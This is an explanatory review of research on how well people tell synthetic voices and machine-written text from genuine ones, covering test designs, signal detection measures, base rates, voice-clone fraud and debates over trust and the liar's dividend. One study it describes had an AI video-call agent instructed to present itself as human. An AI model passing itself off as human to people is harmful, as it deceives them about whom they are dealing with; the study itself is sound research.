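# How well people detect synthetic voices and texts, and how that shapes trust

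## Synthetic voices and texts, and how detection is measured

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer model produces, either from written text or by converting one person's voice into another's. Machine-written text comes from a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next word. Both have ordinary uses, such as reading aids, satellite navigation and drafting letters, but both are also used for fraud. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person. A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered so that it passes for a genuine record. "Genuine" here means recorded from a real person or written by one. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which fraudsters used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive and took 243,000 dollars from a British energy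 company, and a 2024 case in which American primary voters received automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice.

People judging whether a voice or text is synthetic can mistake a fake for the real thing, or mistake the words of a real caller, student or witness for a fake. Studies differ considerably in how they make their fakes and how they count these two errors, which accounts for much of the disagreement between their headline figures.

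### How machines produce speech and text

A text-to-speech system first turns written words into a phonetic transcription. An acoustic model then predicts, moment by moment, how much energy the voice should have at each frequency, and a vocoder turns that prediction into a sound wave. Voice conversion starts from a recording. The system extracts the spoken content and pitch, combines them with a numerical profile of the target speaker, and generates the same sentence in the target's voice. Voice cloning generates speech from text using a speaker profile computed from a reference recording. Older cloning systems needed a large collection of one person's speech, while the newest need a few seconds.

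Sun and colleagues trace the audible faults of early synthetic speech to how the systems worked. Early systems stitched together recorded snippets, so listeners could hear the joins, and the intonation sounded mechanical. Later statistical systems predicted averages over many recordings, which made voices smooth but flat and slightly muffled. Neural networks that learn to turn text into sound, such as Google's WaveNet of 2016, removed most of these faults. Early versions still skipped or repeated words in long passages until designers added explicit control over the length of each sound. Most current systems use one of two methods. Diffusion models start with noise and remove it in steps until speech remains. Other models represent sound as a string of discrete codes and, given a short sample of the target voice, predict the codes one at a time.

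A large language model does the same with words. During training, it processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal weights until it gives high probability to the token, a word or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Developers then train it further on sample answers and people's ratings of its output. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Early text generators used only the previous few words and became incoherent within a sentence or two. Current models take in many thousands of words at once, so the contradictions, loops and broken grammar that once marked machine prose have become rare. Because the draw is random, the same request produces different wording each time, and readers can learn a model's stylistic tendencies but not a fixed pattern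 that identifies its text.

Speech synthesis models can still slip into an odd accent on rare words, and they tend towards the average speaker, losing some of what makes a voice individual. They also do not reliably hesitate on their own, but people can write hesitations into the script. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) added "uh", "um" and small repetitions to the scripts they fed to a commercial voice generator, and many listeners took these as proof of a human speaker. Live conversation is harder to fake. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) combined a language model, a synthetic voice and an animated face into an agent that can hold a video call. It took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between human speakers.

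### Test formats and what they do to the score

Most studies present one item at a time and ask whether it is genuine or synthetic. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used this format in an online game. Each round played one English clip, which had an even chance of being genuine. Players could replay it as often as they liked before choosing "real" or "fake", and they saw the right answer immediately afterwards. Replays and feedback raise scores, and a person answering the phone has neither. The game also lowered scores by showing a speech system less often the more reliably players caught it, with a weight of roughly one minus the players' accuracy on that system. A system that 90% of players catch gets a weight of about 0.1 and one that fools half of them gets 0.5, so the second appears five times as often. The overall score therefore reflects a set of fakes weighted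 towards the hardest to detect. The 2021 edition used the same rule, so comparing the two editions is sounder than relying on either score alone, although the pool grew from 13 speech systems to 138 in between.

The answer options affect how an accuracy score should be read. Bhatti and colleagues played 22 people sixteen openings of scam calls, eight in two synthetic voices and eight by two hired speakers. Both sets used the same scripts at the same loudness, so listeners could not rely on wording or volume. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as an error. Pressing the three buttons at random would score 33%, so the reported accuracy of 37.5% is slightly above chance, although it looks low beside a 50% benchmark. With only two human speakers, one who happened to sound wooden would also lower accuracy on half of the genuine clips.

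In a forced-choice test, the participant gets a genuine item and a synthetic one together and picks out the fake. *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mai and colleagues used both this format and single clips with 529 listeners in English and Mandarin. People of the same ability score higher on pairs than on single items, because they only have to judge which of two voices sounds odder, not how odd a voice must sound before it counts as fake. In daily life, people rarely have a genuine version to compare with a phone call or an essay, so single-item scores are a better guide to how well they detect fakes there.

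In marking tasks, listeners flag the moments in a clip that sound synthetic, which shows where their suspicion falls in a way a yes-or-no answer cannot. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark twenty clips, of which five were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten were genuine speech with synthetic stretches spliced in. They divided each clip into 0.2-second windows, allowed 0.2 seconds of slack around each mark, and scored every window as right or wrong. A ten-second clip has fifty windows, so a single flag on a fully synthetic clip earns credit for only two or three of them, about 5%, even if the listener recognised the whole clip as synthetic. The group's verdict on a clip was "fully synthetic" only if marks covered more than 70% of its length, and none of the five fully synthetic clips reached that threshold. Unmarked windows of genuine speech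 count as correct, so a listener who never marks anything scores 100% on the genuine clips.

Judging whole sentences avoids disputes over boundaries. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners, specialists who analyse recordings as evidence, classified recordings, some only partly fake, sentence by sentence. But this method produced few judgments. For each speech system, the partly fake English recordings yielded 18 judgments of synthetic sentences, so one changed answer moves the rate by more than five percentage points.

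Participants in all these tests know that they are looking for fakes. Malinka and colleagues instead told 31 people that they were testing the usability of voice messages. They played a game with them over WhatsApp in which each of five messages gave three facts about a country, one of them false. One message used a synthetic version of the narrator's voice. The instructions invited people to report anything unusual, and a questionnaire afterwards began with general questions about voice messages and gradually led up to revealing the fake. Only one of the 31 (3.2%) noticed, compared with 67% to 94% in the team's tests where participants were told about the fakes, which used other recordings and a different group. Forewarning probably explains much of that gap, but not all of it, because the team also added steady background noise to every message to hide a difference in hiss, and that noise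 may have hidden other signs of synthesis.

An unannounced test can err the other way. Barrington and colleagues put 200 people on a video call with an agent instructed to present itself as human, and only afterwards asked how long they had taken to realise that it was an AI. That question revealed that the agent was an AI, so participants who had felt only a vague unease could honestly remember it as recognition. The 80.5% who reported realising within ten seconds are therefore better read as an upper limit. No participant talked to a real person, so the study could not measure how often people mistake a person for a machine. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* includes this control. One group watched a deepfake among four authentic videos, another watched only authentic ones, and the researchers compared how many people in each group had noticed something odd.

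### Two quantities behind one score

A single accuracy figure combines two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic items that people call synthetic. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine items that they call synthetic. When half the items are synthetic, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, so very different pairs of H and F can produce the same accuracy.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study faint sounds and lights, separates the two. Suppose that every item gives the listener some impression of fakeness. Synthetic items give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap: some real voices sound canned and some fakes sound warm. The listener picks a threshold and says "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. Two numbers then describe the listener. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between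 the average impressions of the two sets, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell the two sets apart at all. A negative c means a leaning towards "fake", a positive c a leaning towards "genuine". (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading, so the sign convention needs checking in each paper.)

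Take two groups that both score 70% on a test in which half the clips are synthetic.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 70% | 85% |
| False alarm rate F | 30% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 1.036 |
| z(F) | −0.524 | −0.126 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| c | 0 | −0.46 |

The groups separate real from fake about equally well, but Group B sets its threshold almost half a standard deviation towards answering "fake". As a result, it misses half as many fakes as Group A and wrongly labels 50% more genuine speakers as fake.

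If Group A became as suspicious as Group B without hearing any better, d′ would stay at 1.05 and c would move to −0.46. Its hit rate would rise from 70% to about 84%, which would look like better detection in a study that played only fakes. But its false alarm rate would also rise, from 30% to about 47%, and its overall accuracy would fall to 68%. This is general distrust, meaning doubt about genuine and synthetic material alike, and a rising hit rate alone cannot distinguish it from skill. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on jurors, which found that different definitions of reasonable doubt changed their willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants.

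The theory also predicts how much higher people will score on pairs than on single clips. If its assumptions hold, the expected score on a two-item forced choice is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Group A, with 70% on single clips, would score about 77% on pairs. A 70% in a study using single clips and a 77% in a study using pairs may therefore reflect the same ability to detect synthetic voices.

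These measures separate ability from bias cleanly only if impressions of genuine and synthetic items follow normal curves with the same spread, and the equal spread is often doubtful. Checking it requires graded answers ("certainly fake", "probably fake" and so on) instead of a yes or no. Short tests cause another problem because z(100%) is infinite. A listener who catches all eight synthetic clips in a sixteen-clip test has no finite d′ until the analyst adjusts the rate, commonly by subtracting half an item, which turns eight out of eight into 94%. The formulas also have no place for "unsure" answers. Counting these as "not called fake" lowers both H and F and pushes c towards "genuine", which may explain some of the mild lean towards "human" that Bhatti and colleagues found.

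### Base rates and calibration

Laboratory tests usually make half of the items synthetic. Outside the laboratory this share, called the base rate, may be far lower, and the lower it is, the less likely a "fake" judgment is to be correct. Suppose that 2% (an invented figure) of the calls a person receives are synthetic, and that the person performs like Group A. Of 1,000 calls, 20 are synthetic, and the person flags 14 of them. The person also flags 30% of the 980 genuine calls, or 294. Of the 308 flagged calls, only 14, or about 4.5%, are synthetic.

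The judgment is still somewhat informative, since a flagged call is more than twice as likely to be synthetic as a call picked at random. But acting on it would mean turning away 21 real callers for every impostor. With the hit rate still at 70%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.4% for half of the flagged calls to be fake. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a person who never suspects anyone scores 98%. Group A still scores 70%, while Group B, which matched it in the laboratory, drops to 56%.

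People are probably less ready to call a voice or text synthetic in daily life than in the laboratory, contrary to what the calculation assumes. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined crisis-counselling chats in which the counsellors were people, and clients voiced a suspicion of AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. These unprompted false alarms were far rarer than the one in three found in announced tests, though the count leaves out clients who wondered but didn't say so. False alarm rates from announced tests therefore show what people do once they have started to ask whether a voice or text is real.

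Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Calibration differs from discriminability. A listener who cannot tell real from fake and says "fifty-fifty" every time has a d′ of zero and perfect calibration. Researchers often report the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. Bhatti and colleagues computed it from a verbal scale running from "very confident" to "not confident at all", so its size depends on the percentage the analyst assigns to each phrase. The gap also depends on how accuracy is scored. Counting "unsure" as an error, for example, makes people look more overconfident than they are.

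## Four views of what people can detect and what that does to trust

Researchers who accept the same detection scores draw different conclusions from them, partly because they worry about different errors. Some worry mostly about impostors and fabricated recordings, and want machines to do the detecting because people do it badly. A second group thinks people can learn to detect fakes. A third, which began with two American legal scholars, fears that the public will stop believing genuine recordings. A fourth holds that people decide what to believe mostly by asking where it came from and what else supports it, so poor detection harms trust less than one would expect from the scores.

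### Perception no longer works as a safeguard

Sun and colleagues start from the premise that synthetic voices would do little harm if listeners could reliably recognise them, and conclude that unaided hearing is not good enough under realistic conditions. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, argue from a test that favoured the listener. Their participants knew that some clips were fake, could replay them freely, and heard the output of a speech model that was already dated. They still misjudged more than a quarter of the single clips. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly, and spending longer did not help. Listeners who were wrong gave the same reasons as those who were right, mostly pauses, tone and intonation, so there was no obvious better cue to teach. Someone who answers an unexpected call has none of these advantages and may face a much better synthesiser.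 Mai and colleagues therefore call it "unrealistic" to try to improve human detection, and want researchers to work on automated detectors instead.

Voice clones make the problem worse because people also identify each other by voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a survey that imitated a social media feed, participants were about as accurate as chance at telling real images, audio and video from synthetic ones. Those who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than the rest.

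People who hold this view propose several replacements for human perception. Automated detectors learn from labelled examples and then score new material. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that software can later look for it. Provenance systems instead document genuine material, with a camera or editing program attaching a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The best-known standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

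Supporters of these tools concede that none of them is secure. The detectors that Mai and colleagues trained were perfect on material like their training data but failed badly on unfamiliar recordings. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers will be able to remove or undermine every method of marking content, and that malicious output from openly available models will carry no marks. It estimates that image and video detectors are roughly 95% accurate, but only on output from known generators and when nobody is trying to evade detection. If only 2% of items were fake, most alarms from a detector that was 95% accurate on both fakes and genuine items would be false.

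Mai and colleagues suggest pooling many listeners' judgments until detectors improve. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a similar idea on Reddit, where forum members work out together whether an item is real. The case for machines therefore depends less on how well detectors work now than on the expectation that engineers can improve them, while human hearing can't be improved much.

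Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices and also concluded that people generally do not beat chance reliably at detecting AI content, although listeners did in all three voice studies. He asks whether the ability to tell should matter so much to what people trust, rather than recommending detectors, which puts him closer to the fourth view.

### Detection is a skill that some people have and others can learn

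A group can score near chance on average even if a few of its members are very good at detection. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five such readers, all of whom regularly used language models for writing or editing. Without any training, the five were wrong on only one of 300 articles when judged by majority vote. Readers who did not use language models for writing performed near chance, yet felt sure of their answers. On this view, the general public scores poorly mostly because few people have learned what to look for. Russell and colleagues recommend hiring experienced readers when the stakes are high, since they can explain their verdicts, unlike most automatic detectors.

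In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) suggest that few people can recognise machine-written text because hardly anyone has been properly tested on it, so people don't discover that they lack the skill and their mistaken theories survive. Their Czech readers, for example, expected the human text to be easier to read, but generally found the machine's text easier. Readers who learned the right answer after each pair of texts became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Readers who got no answers made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Better-judged confidence is useful even to people who never become good detectors, because a teacher who has learned that she cannot tell is less likely to accuse an honest student.

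The two teams disagree about where the skill comes from. Russell and colleagues credit frequent use, whereas Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used language models and how well they did. The difference may lie in what they counted as use. Milička and colleagues asked about use of any kind, while Russell and colleagues' near-chance group included people who used the models for things other than writing. Someone who edits a model's prose every day knows which sentences the model wrote, which is close to having labelled examples. Russell and colleagues also found one excellent reader first and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so their study is good evidence that such readers exist but doesn't tell us much about how common they are.

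All of this concerns text. Mai and colleagues found that training helped listeners little, but the training consisted of five labelled fakes, and listeners got no feedback during the test. The study therefore doesn't show whether listeners could learn from feedback as the Czech readers did.

### The greater harm is disbelief of what is genuine

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely claiming that genuine evidence is fake. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) first survey the harms that arise when people believe a fabrication, from blackmail to election interference. They then point out that people can also lie by denying something true. A guilty person might fabricate a video that seems to clear them, but they consider this risky because an expert could expose it. Denouncing the genuine recording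 as fake avoids that risk because there is no forgery to expose.

1. Making deepfakes takes knowledge and data, not scarce materials, so the ability to make them will spread whatever anyone does to contain it.
2. As it spreads, the public learns, partly through deliberate education, that audio and video can be convincing and false.
3. That knowledge makes people readier to doubt recordings, and they can apply the doubt to a genuine recording as easily as to a fake.
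4. A person whom a genuine recording incriminates can therefore call it a deepfake and sound credible.
5. People tend to accept what suits their existing beliefs, so those who already favour the accused get a convenient excuse to dismiss the evidence.
6. The liar's gain therefore grows in proportion to the success of efforts to educate the public.

The last step is the most uncomfortable, because what usually protects people against deception now helps liars. Chesney and Citron do not expect technology to solve this problem. Detection software would have to keep pace with each new generation of fakes, and some viewers would not accept its results anyway. They fear that news organisations will hesitate to report real events, and that once people stop agreeing on facts, power will pass to whoever has the most prominent voice, which benefits authoritarian leaders.

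The argument is a forecast, and steps 3 and 4 are claims about psychology that need evidence. Step 3 amounts to general distrust. Step 4 assumes that the public learns about deepfakes but not that guilty people use them as an excuse. An audience that has heard several guilty people falsely claim "deepfake" might trust the next denial less, so the dividend would shrink as awareness spread. Experiments have since tested whether such denials help the accused.

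More recent work gives this view some support. Müller and Choong report that their players caught fakes about as often as players in 2021 did but mistook genuine voices for fakes more often, and they suggest that lost trust in real audio may be a bigger threat than deception. But the fakes had also improved, so some of the extra mistakes may come from real and synthetic voices being harder to tell apart. People have begun to argue that evidence against them may be fake. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, in *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*, point to a defendant in a case over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, to Tesla's lawyers, who argued that a video of Elon Musk could be fake, and to Russia before the European Court of Human Rights.

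### Trust rests mainly on sources, corroboration and context

Most detection tests deliberately give participants only the item itself. Participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* could not look up a source or compare reports, which the paper lists as a limitation. People who hold the fourth view think trust depends mostly on this missing information.

Courts provide their clearest example. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that forgery is an old problem for which judges already have tools. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), a summary of a talk she gave, traces the problem to the 1860s, when courts had to deal with photographs faked by double exposure. Whoever offers a recording at trial has to show that it is what they say it is, often through a witness, and the other side can ask who made it, who has held it since and whether anyone altered it. Lawyers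 who knowingly present a fake risk their licence. Pfefferkorn accepts that the liar's dividend has appeared in court, as litigants have claimed without evidence that damning recordings or images might be deepfakes, but says that judges have dismissed these claims.

Jenkins and colleagues, who work on a Swansea University project that also uses a mock trial, found something similar among ordinary people. They showed participants genuine footage from the war in Syria and saw no general tendency to disbelieve it. Participants checked it much as an investigative journalist would, considering the background voices, the bystander's account and the technical quality of the video. A good fake could have all of these too, so the study is better evidence about whether people reject genuine footage than about whether they would catch a fake. The researchers also take the third view seriously, writing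 that the biggest danger may be that people dismiss real footage.

Ramos extends the argument to writing. He thinks admissions staff should value a personal statement for the verifiable facts in it, since polished prose was never good evidence of ability and richer applicants could always pay for it. Likewise, a reader can check a scientific paper's methods whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory gives this view a psychological basis. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then they do not even consider whether the speaker is honest. Checking every message would be an impossible burden. Levine also considers the habit sensible because most communication is honest, though it leaves people open to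 occasional deceit. Triggers include an evident motive to lie, a suspicious manner, a statement the listener knows to be false, or a warning from a third party.

If Levine is right, knowing that deepfakes exist should change little, because it gives people no reason to doubt a particular call or video. Unprompted suspicion was rare in the crisis-counselling chats, which fits that prediction. A laboratory test, however, is itself a trigger, since it asks people outright whether an item is fake. The theory can also support views other than the fourth. The same default that protects genuine speakers lets impostors through, and a politician who announces "that recording is a deepfake" provides the kind of trigger Levine describes. He built the theory to explain how people judge one another's honesty, which is slightly different from judging whether a speaker is who they sound like.

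### Where the views fit together and where they part

The first view strengthens the third, because people who cannot recognise a fake by listening cannot expose a false denial by listening either. The first and second agree about untrained people but differ over whether training them is worthwhile. The third and fourth may both be right in different places. A court makes someone vouch for a recording and lets a judge throw out a baseless objection, while a social media feed does neither.

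The remedies are harder to reconcile. *As Good as a Coin Toss* and the Swansea researchers both call for campaigns to teach the public about synthetic media. On Chesney and Citron's reasoning, these would help liars unless they also taught people to recognise what is genuine. Mai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports this concern, in which examples and hints helped people catch synthetic faces but also led them to reject more real photographs. Provenance records could have a similar side effect. Pfefferkorn worries that once jurors know about cameras that sign their pictures and can cost 9,000 dollars, lawyers will invite them to doubt anything from an ordinary phone, which would do most harm to people who already struggle to be believed.

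Four disputed points remain, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Do listeners and readers beat chance? Ramos's review suggests that the answer may differ between voices and text. Beating chance would not refute the first view, though, since a person can do so and still be wrong too often to act on the judgment, especially where fakes are rare.
2. Does experience or training help? Discriminability has to rise, not just the hit rate, and the skill has to carry over to models that the person has not met.
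3. Does awareness of deepfakes lower belief in genuine material? Chesney and Citron's argument needs it to. Truth-default theory predicts little change until something casts doubt on a particular item. The useful comparison is between people who have and have not received a warning, judging the same genuine recordings.
4. Do false denials pay? They could fail even if awareness makes people more doubtful, because audiences may see through the excuse. They could also succeed without any general rise in doubt, because the denial itself may be enough to trigger suspicion. Testing this means comparing how people regard an accused person who cries "fake" with how they regard one who stays silent or apologises.

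## How well listeners recognise synthetic voices

In an experiment by Mai and colleagues, 260 participants judged one clip at a time and caught 73% of the synthetic clips, a figure that later papers often quote. They also called 32% of the genuine clips fake, so they were right about 70% of the time overall. The other 269 participants heard each sentence twice, once from a human speaker and once from the synthesiser, and picked out the fake in 86% of pairs. Pairs are easier to judge than single clips, but the single-clip scores correspond to a d′ of about 1.07, which predicts only about 78% correct on pairs. The extra eight points probably arose because both clips in a pair had the same wording and voice, so almost any difference between them came from the synthesis.

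The fakes came from VITS, a freely available text-to-speech model trained on recordings of two women, one reading English and the other Mandarin. Listeners did about equally well in the two languages. Hearing labelled fakes beforehand raised their scores by 3.8 points on a scale that gave more credit for correct answers when listeners were confident. Other experiments have found accuracy below this one's 73%, and a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 62% for audio. Speech synthesis has changed so much since the experiment that the 73% is now mostly of historical interest.

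### The same game in 2021 and 2026

Müller and Choong provide the best evidence of change over time because they repeated an online game that Müller had first run with Karla Pizzi and Jennifer Williams. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) reports the first edition, in which 472 players judged genuine clips and fakes from 13 speech systems. Players' scores averaged 72.8% over all rounds, but later papers often give the result as 80%, which Malinka and colleagues describe as the level at which scores settled after some practice.

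The 2026 edition attracted 1,768 players, who made 35,532 judgments about genuine clips and fakes from 138 systems. They were right 68.7% of the time. Accuracy on fakes had changed little, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine clips had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%.

Players found some kinds of fake much harder to detect than others. They caught 61.3% of clips from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, and 65.9% from systems that generate sound codes one at a time. They caught 75.4% of clips from older designs that translate a whole sentence into sound, and 76.8% from flow-matching systems, which are close relatives of diffusion models. The easiest fakes, at 85.9%, came from ASVspoof 5, a collection that researchers built to test automatic detectors.

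Players did not know which system they were hearing, so the same false alarm rate of 35.9% applies to all of these groups. With that rate, the hit rates give a d′ of about 0.65 for commercial services and 1.44 for the ASVspoof 5 fakes. Commercial services are cheap and easy to use, and players found their voices the hardest to recognise, so an average over 138 systems is a poor guide to how well listeners would recognise the voice a fraudster would choose.

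Players improved a little with practice, averaging 67.0% in their first five rounds, compared with 71.0% among those who had played more than fifteen. The gains stopped after about 20 rounds. Some of the difference may come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 people were still playing at round 50. Age and native language made little difference in 2026, although native speakers had a clearer advantage in 2021. People who gave themselves the top score for computer skills had a median of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else.

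### Poorer discrimination or more suspicion

Müller and Choong argue from these results that players are no worse at hearing the traces of synthesis but have grown more sceptical of all recorded speech. If that were the whole explanation, c, the measure of bias, would have changed but d′ would not. Calculated from the published rates, d′ fell from 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026, while c moved from about 0 to −0.10, a slight lean towards "fake".

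The table compares the 2021 and 2026 editions with two hypothetical ones. In the first hypothetical edition, players tell real clips from fake as well as they did in 2021, but are suspicious enough to match the 2026 score on genuine clips. In the second, they tell them apart only as well as they did in 2026, but have no bias towards answering "real" or "fake".

| | 2021 | 2026 | Only bias changes | Only discriminability changes |
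|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fakes | 72.9% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| Accuracy on genuine clips | 72.7% | 64.1% | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.00 |

If players had only become more suspicious, their detection of fakes would have risen to about 80%. Instead, it fell slightly, to 71%. Of the 8.6 points they lost on genuine clips, roughly five correspond to poorer discrimination and the other three or four to a greater readiness to say "fake". Without that readiness, they would have been expected to detect only 68% of fakes, so the slight fall understates how much their discrimination worsened.

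The value of d′ depends on both the listeners and the clips, and the clips had changed a great deal, so a lower d′ does not mean that people's hearing got worse. Part of the fall reflects the mix of clips that players heard, because the game favoured hard fakes and had many more of them to choose from in 2026.

The genuine clips had changed too. The 2021 game used clips from ASVspoof 2019, an earlier test collection, while the 2026 game drew on three sources. One of these, LJSpeech, consists of recordings of a woman reading from non-fiction books. Mai and colleagues had used the same speaker for their English clips. Listeners in their study called about a third of the genuine clips fake, so recordings of this kind may sound more artificial to people than the 2021 recordings did.

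The mix of real and fake clips is another problem. The design called for equal numbers, but the published scores imply that roughly 65% of the judgments in the final data were about fakes. Accuracy was 64.1% on genuine clips and 71.2% on fakes, which gives the overall figure of 68.7% only at about that mix, and the scores for the separate groups of systems imply the same share. The 2021 scores were too close together to reveal the mix in that edition. Players saw the right answer after every round, so some may have noticed that fakes were more common and answered "fake" more often. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the share of fabrications had no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fake ones, but people could still become readier to say "fake" without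 getting better or worse at telling them apart.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) casts more serious doubt on the scepticism reading. The researchers played the same 40 genuine recordings to two groups of 50 British listeners. One group heard them mixed with 40 invented voices from ElevenLabs, which sounded fairly artificial, and the other with 40 clones of the real speakers. The first group called the genuine voices human 81% of the time, and the second only 62%. Both groups were recruited on the same day in October 2024, so a change in public attitudes can't explain the 19-point gap, which is more than twice the fall that Müller and Choong observed over nearly five years. When the fakes are good, genuine voices no longer stand out, and listeners begin to doubt them.

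The players were also volunteers who found the game online, and most were young. They played anonymously, so nobody can tell how many took part in both editions. Müller works for both Resemble AI and the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, and Resemble AI's own speech system is in the commercial group. This is a reason to seek independent confirmation that commercial fakes are the hardest to detect, though it matters less for the fall in accuracy on genuine clips. The team has published the individual judgments, so others can check the figures. The two editions reliably show that listeners distinguished real from fake clips less well in 2026 than in 2021. Finding out whether people have also become more suspicious in general would require experiments that vary what listeners know about deepfakes but use the same recordings.

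### Clones of real people

Lavan and colleagues made their clones with about four minutes of speech from each person. Listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real speakers human, a d′ of 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. They had already rated every voice for trustworthiness, dominance and how real it sounded, so too little exposure does not explain their failure to tell the two apart. A third group of 50 heard genuine voices, clones and invented voices together. They called 72% of the genuine voices and 70% of the clones human, but only 39% of the invented ones.

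(The paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for telling the invented voices from the genuine ones in that last test. This does not fit its own percentages, which correspond to a d′ of about 0.86. A d′ of 2.93 would mean that listeners were right more than 90% of the time. The paper also defines its signal as a human voice, so a negative c there means a lean towards "human", the reverse of the convention used here.)

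Listeners rated the voices' trustworthiness before anyone mentioned AI. They found the clones about as trustworthy as the genuine speakers, 58.9 against 57.1 on a scale of 100. They rated the invented voices slightly higher than the genuine ones, 57.9 against 53.8. Many listeners later recognised the invented voices as synthetic, so a voice can evidently make a good impression without sounding fully human.

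In this experiment, the researchers removed background noise, breaths and clicks from all the clips, genuine and synthetic, and avoided genuine recordings with reading mistakes. A careful fraudster would also clean up a fake, but someone leaving a real voicemail would not remove their own breathing. This editing probably made the genuine voices sound less alive than they would in daily life, and so made the task harder.

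Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from only two short passages each, recorded through a web page. Another 300 people then judged whether single clips were real or cloned. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices, which is clearly better than chance (d′ of about 0.73, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart). They did better on longer clips and on unscripted ones.

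A second test measured whether a clone sounds like the person it imitates. Another 304 people heard two clips with different wording and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener answered "same person" for every pair of genuine clips from one speaker and for 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone of that speaker. The figure was only 11% when the clips came from two different people whom the researchers had matched for similar voices, and 4% when one clip was a clone of a different person. The imitation was still imperfect, since 59% of listeners accepted every genuine pair from one speaker and only 27% accepted every pair with a clone of that speaker.

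These two judgments matter at different points in a fraud. People who take a call usually first ask themselves who is speaking, and if a clone passes that test, they may never ask whether the voice is synthetic. The listeners had never heard the speakers before, however, so the experiment could not measure how much a daughter's years of memories of her father's voice would help her judge a clone of it.

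### Language, speaking style and familiar voices

Most listening studies use English. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, tested 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese on clips in both languages. They used 40 genuine clips and 40 synthetic versions with the same words in a cloned voice. The team made at least three clones of each clip with ElevenLabs and kept the most convincing one. Participants got no feedback and weren't told how many clips were fake. They correctly judged 59% of clips overall, about 66% of the genuine ones and 52% of the clones.

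This is well below the 73% found in earlier work, but the two sets of fakes had little in common. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that measured accuracy varies dramatically between studies, and lists native language and fluency among the factors researchers have examined. The table below gives the main results on the same scale, with d′ and c calculated from each study's percentages. A positive c means listeners leaned towards answering "genuine".

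| Study | Fakes | Accuracy on fakes | Accuracy on genuine clips | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* | 13 older systems | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Mai and colleagues | One older system | 73.0% | 67.8% | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems, old and new | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Invented commercial voices | 59% | 81% | 1.11 | +0.33 |
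| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
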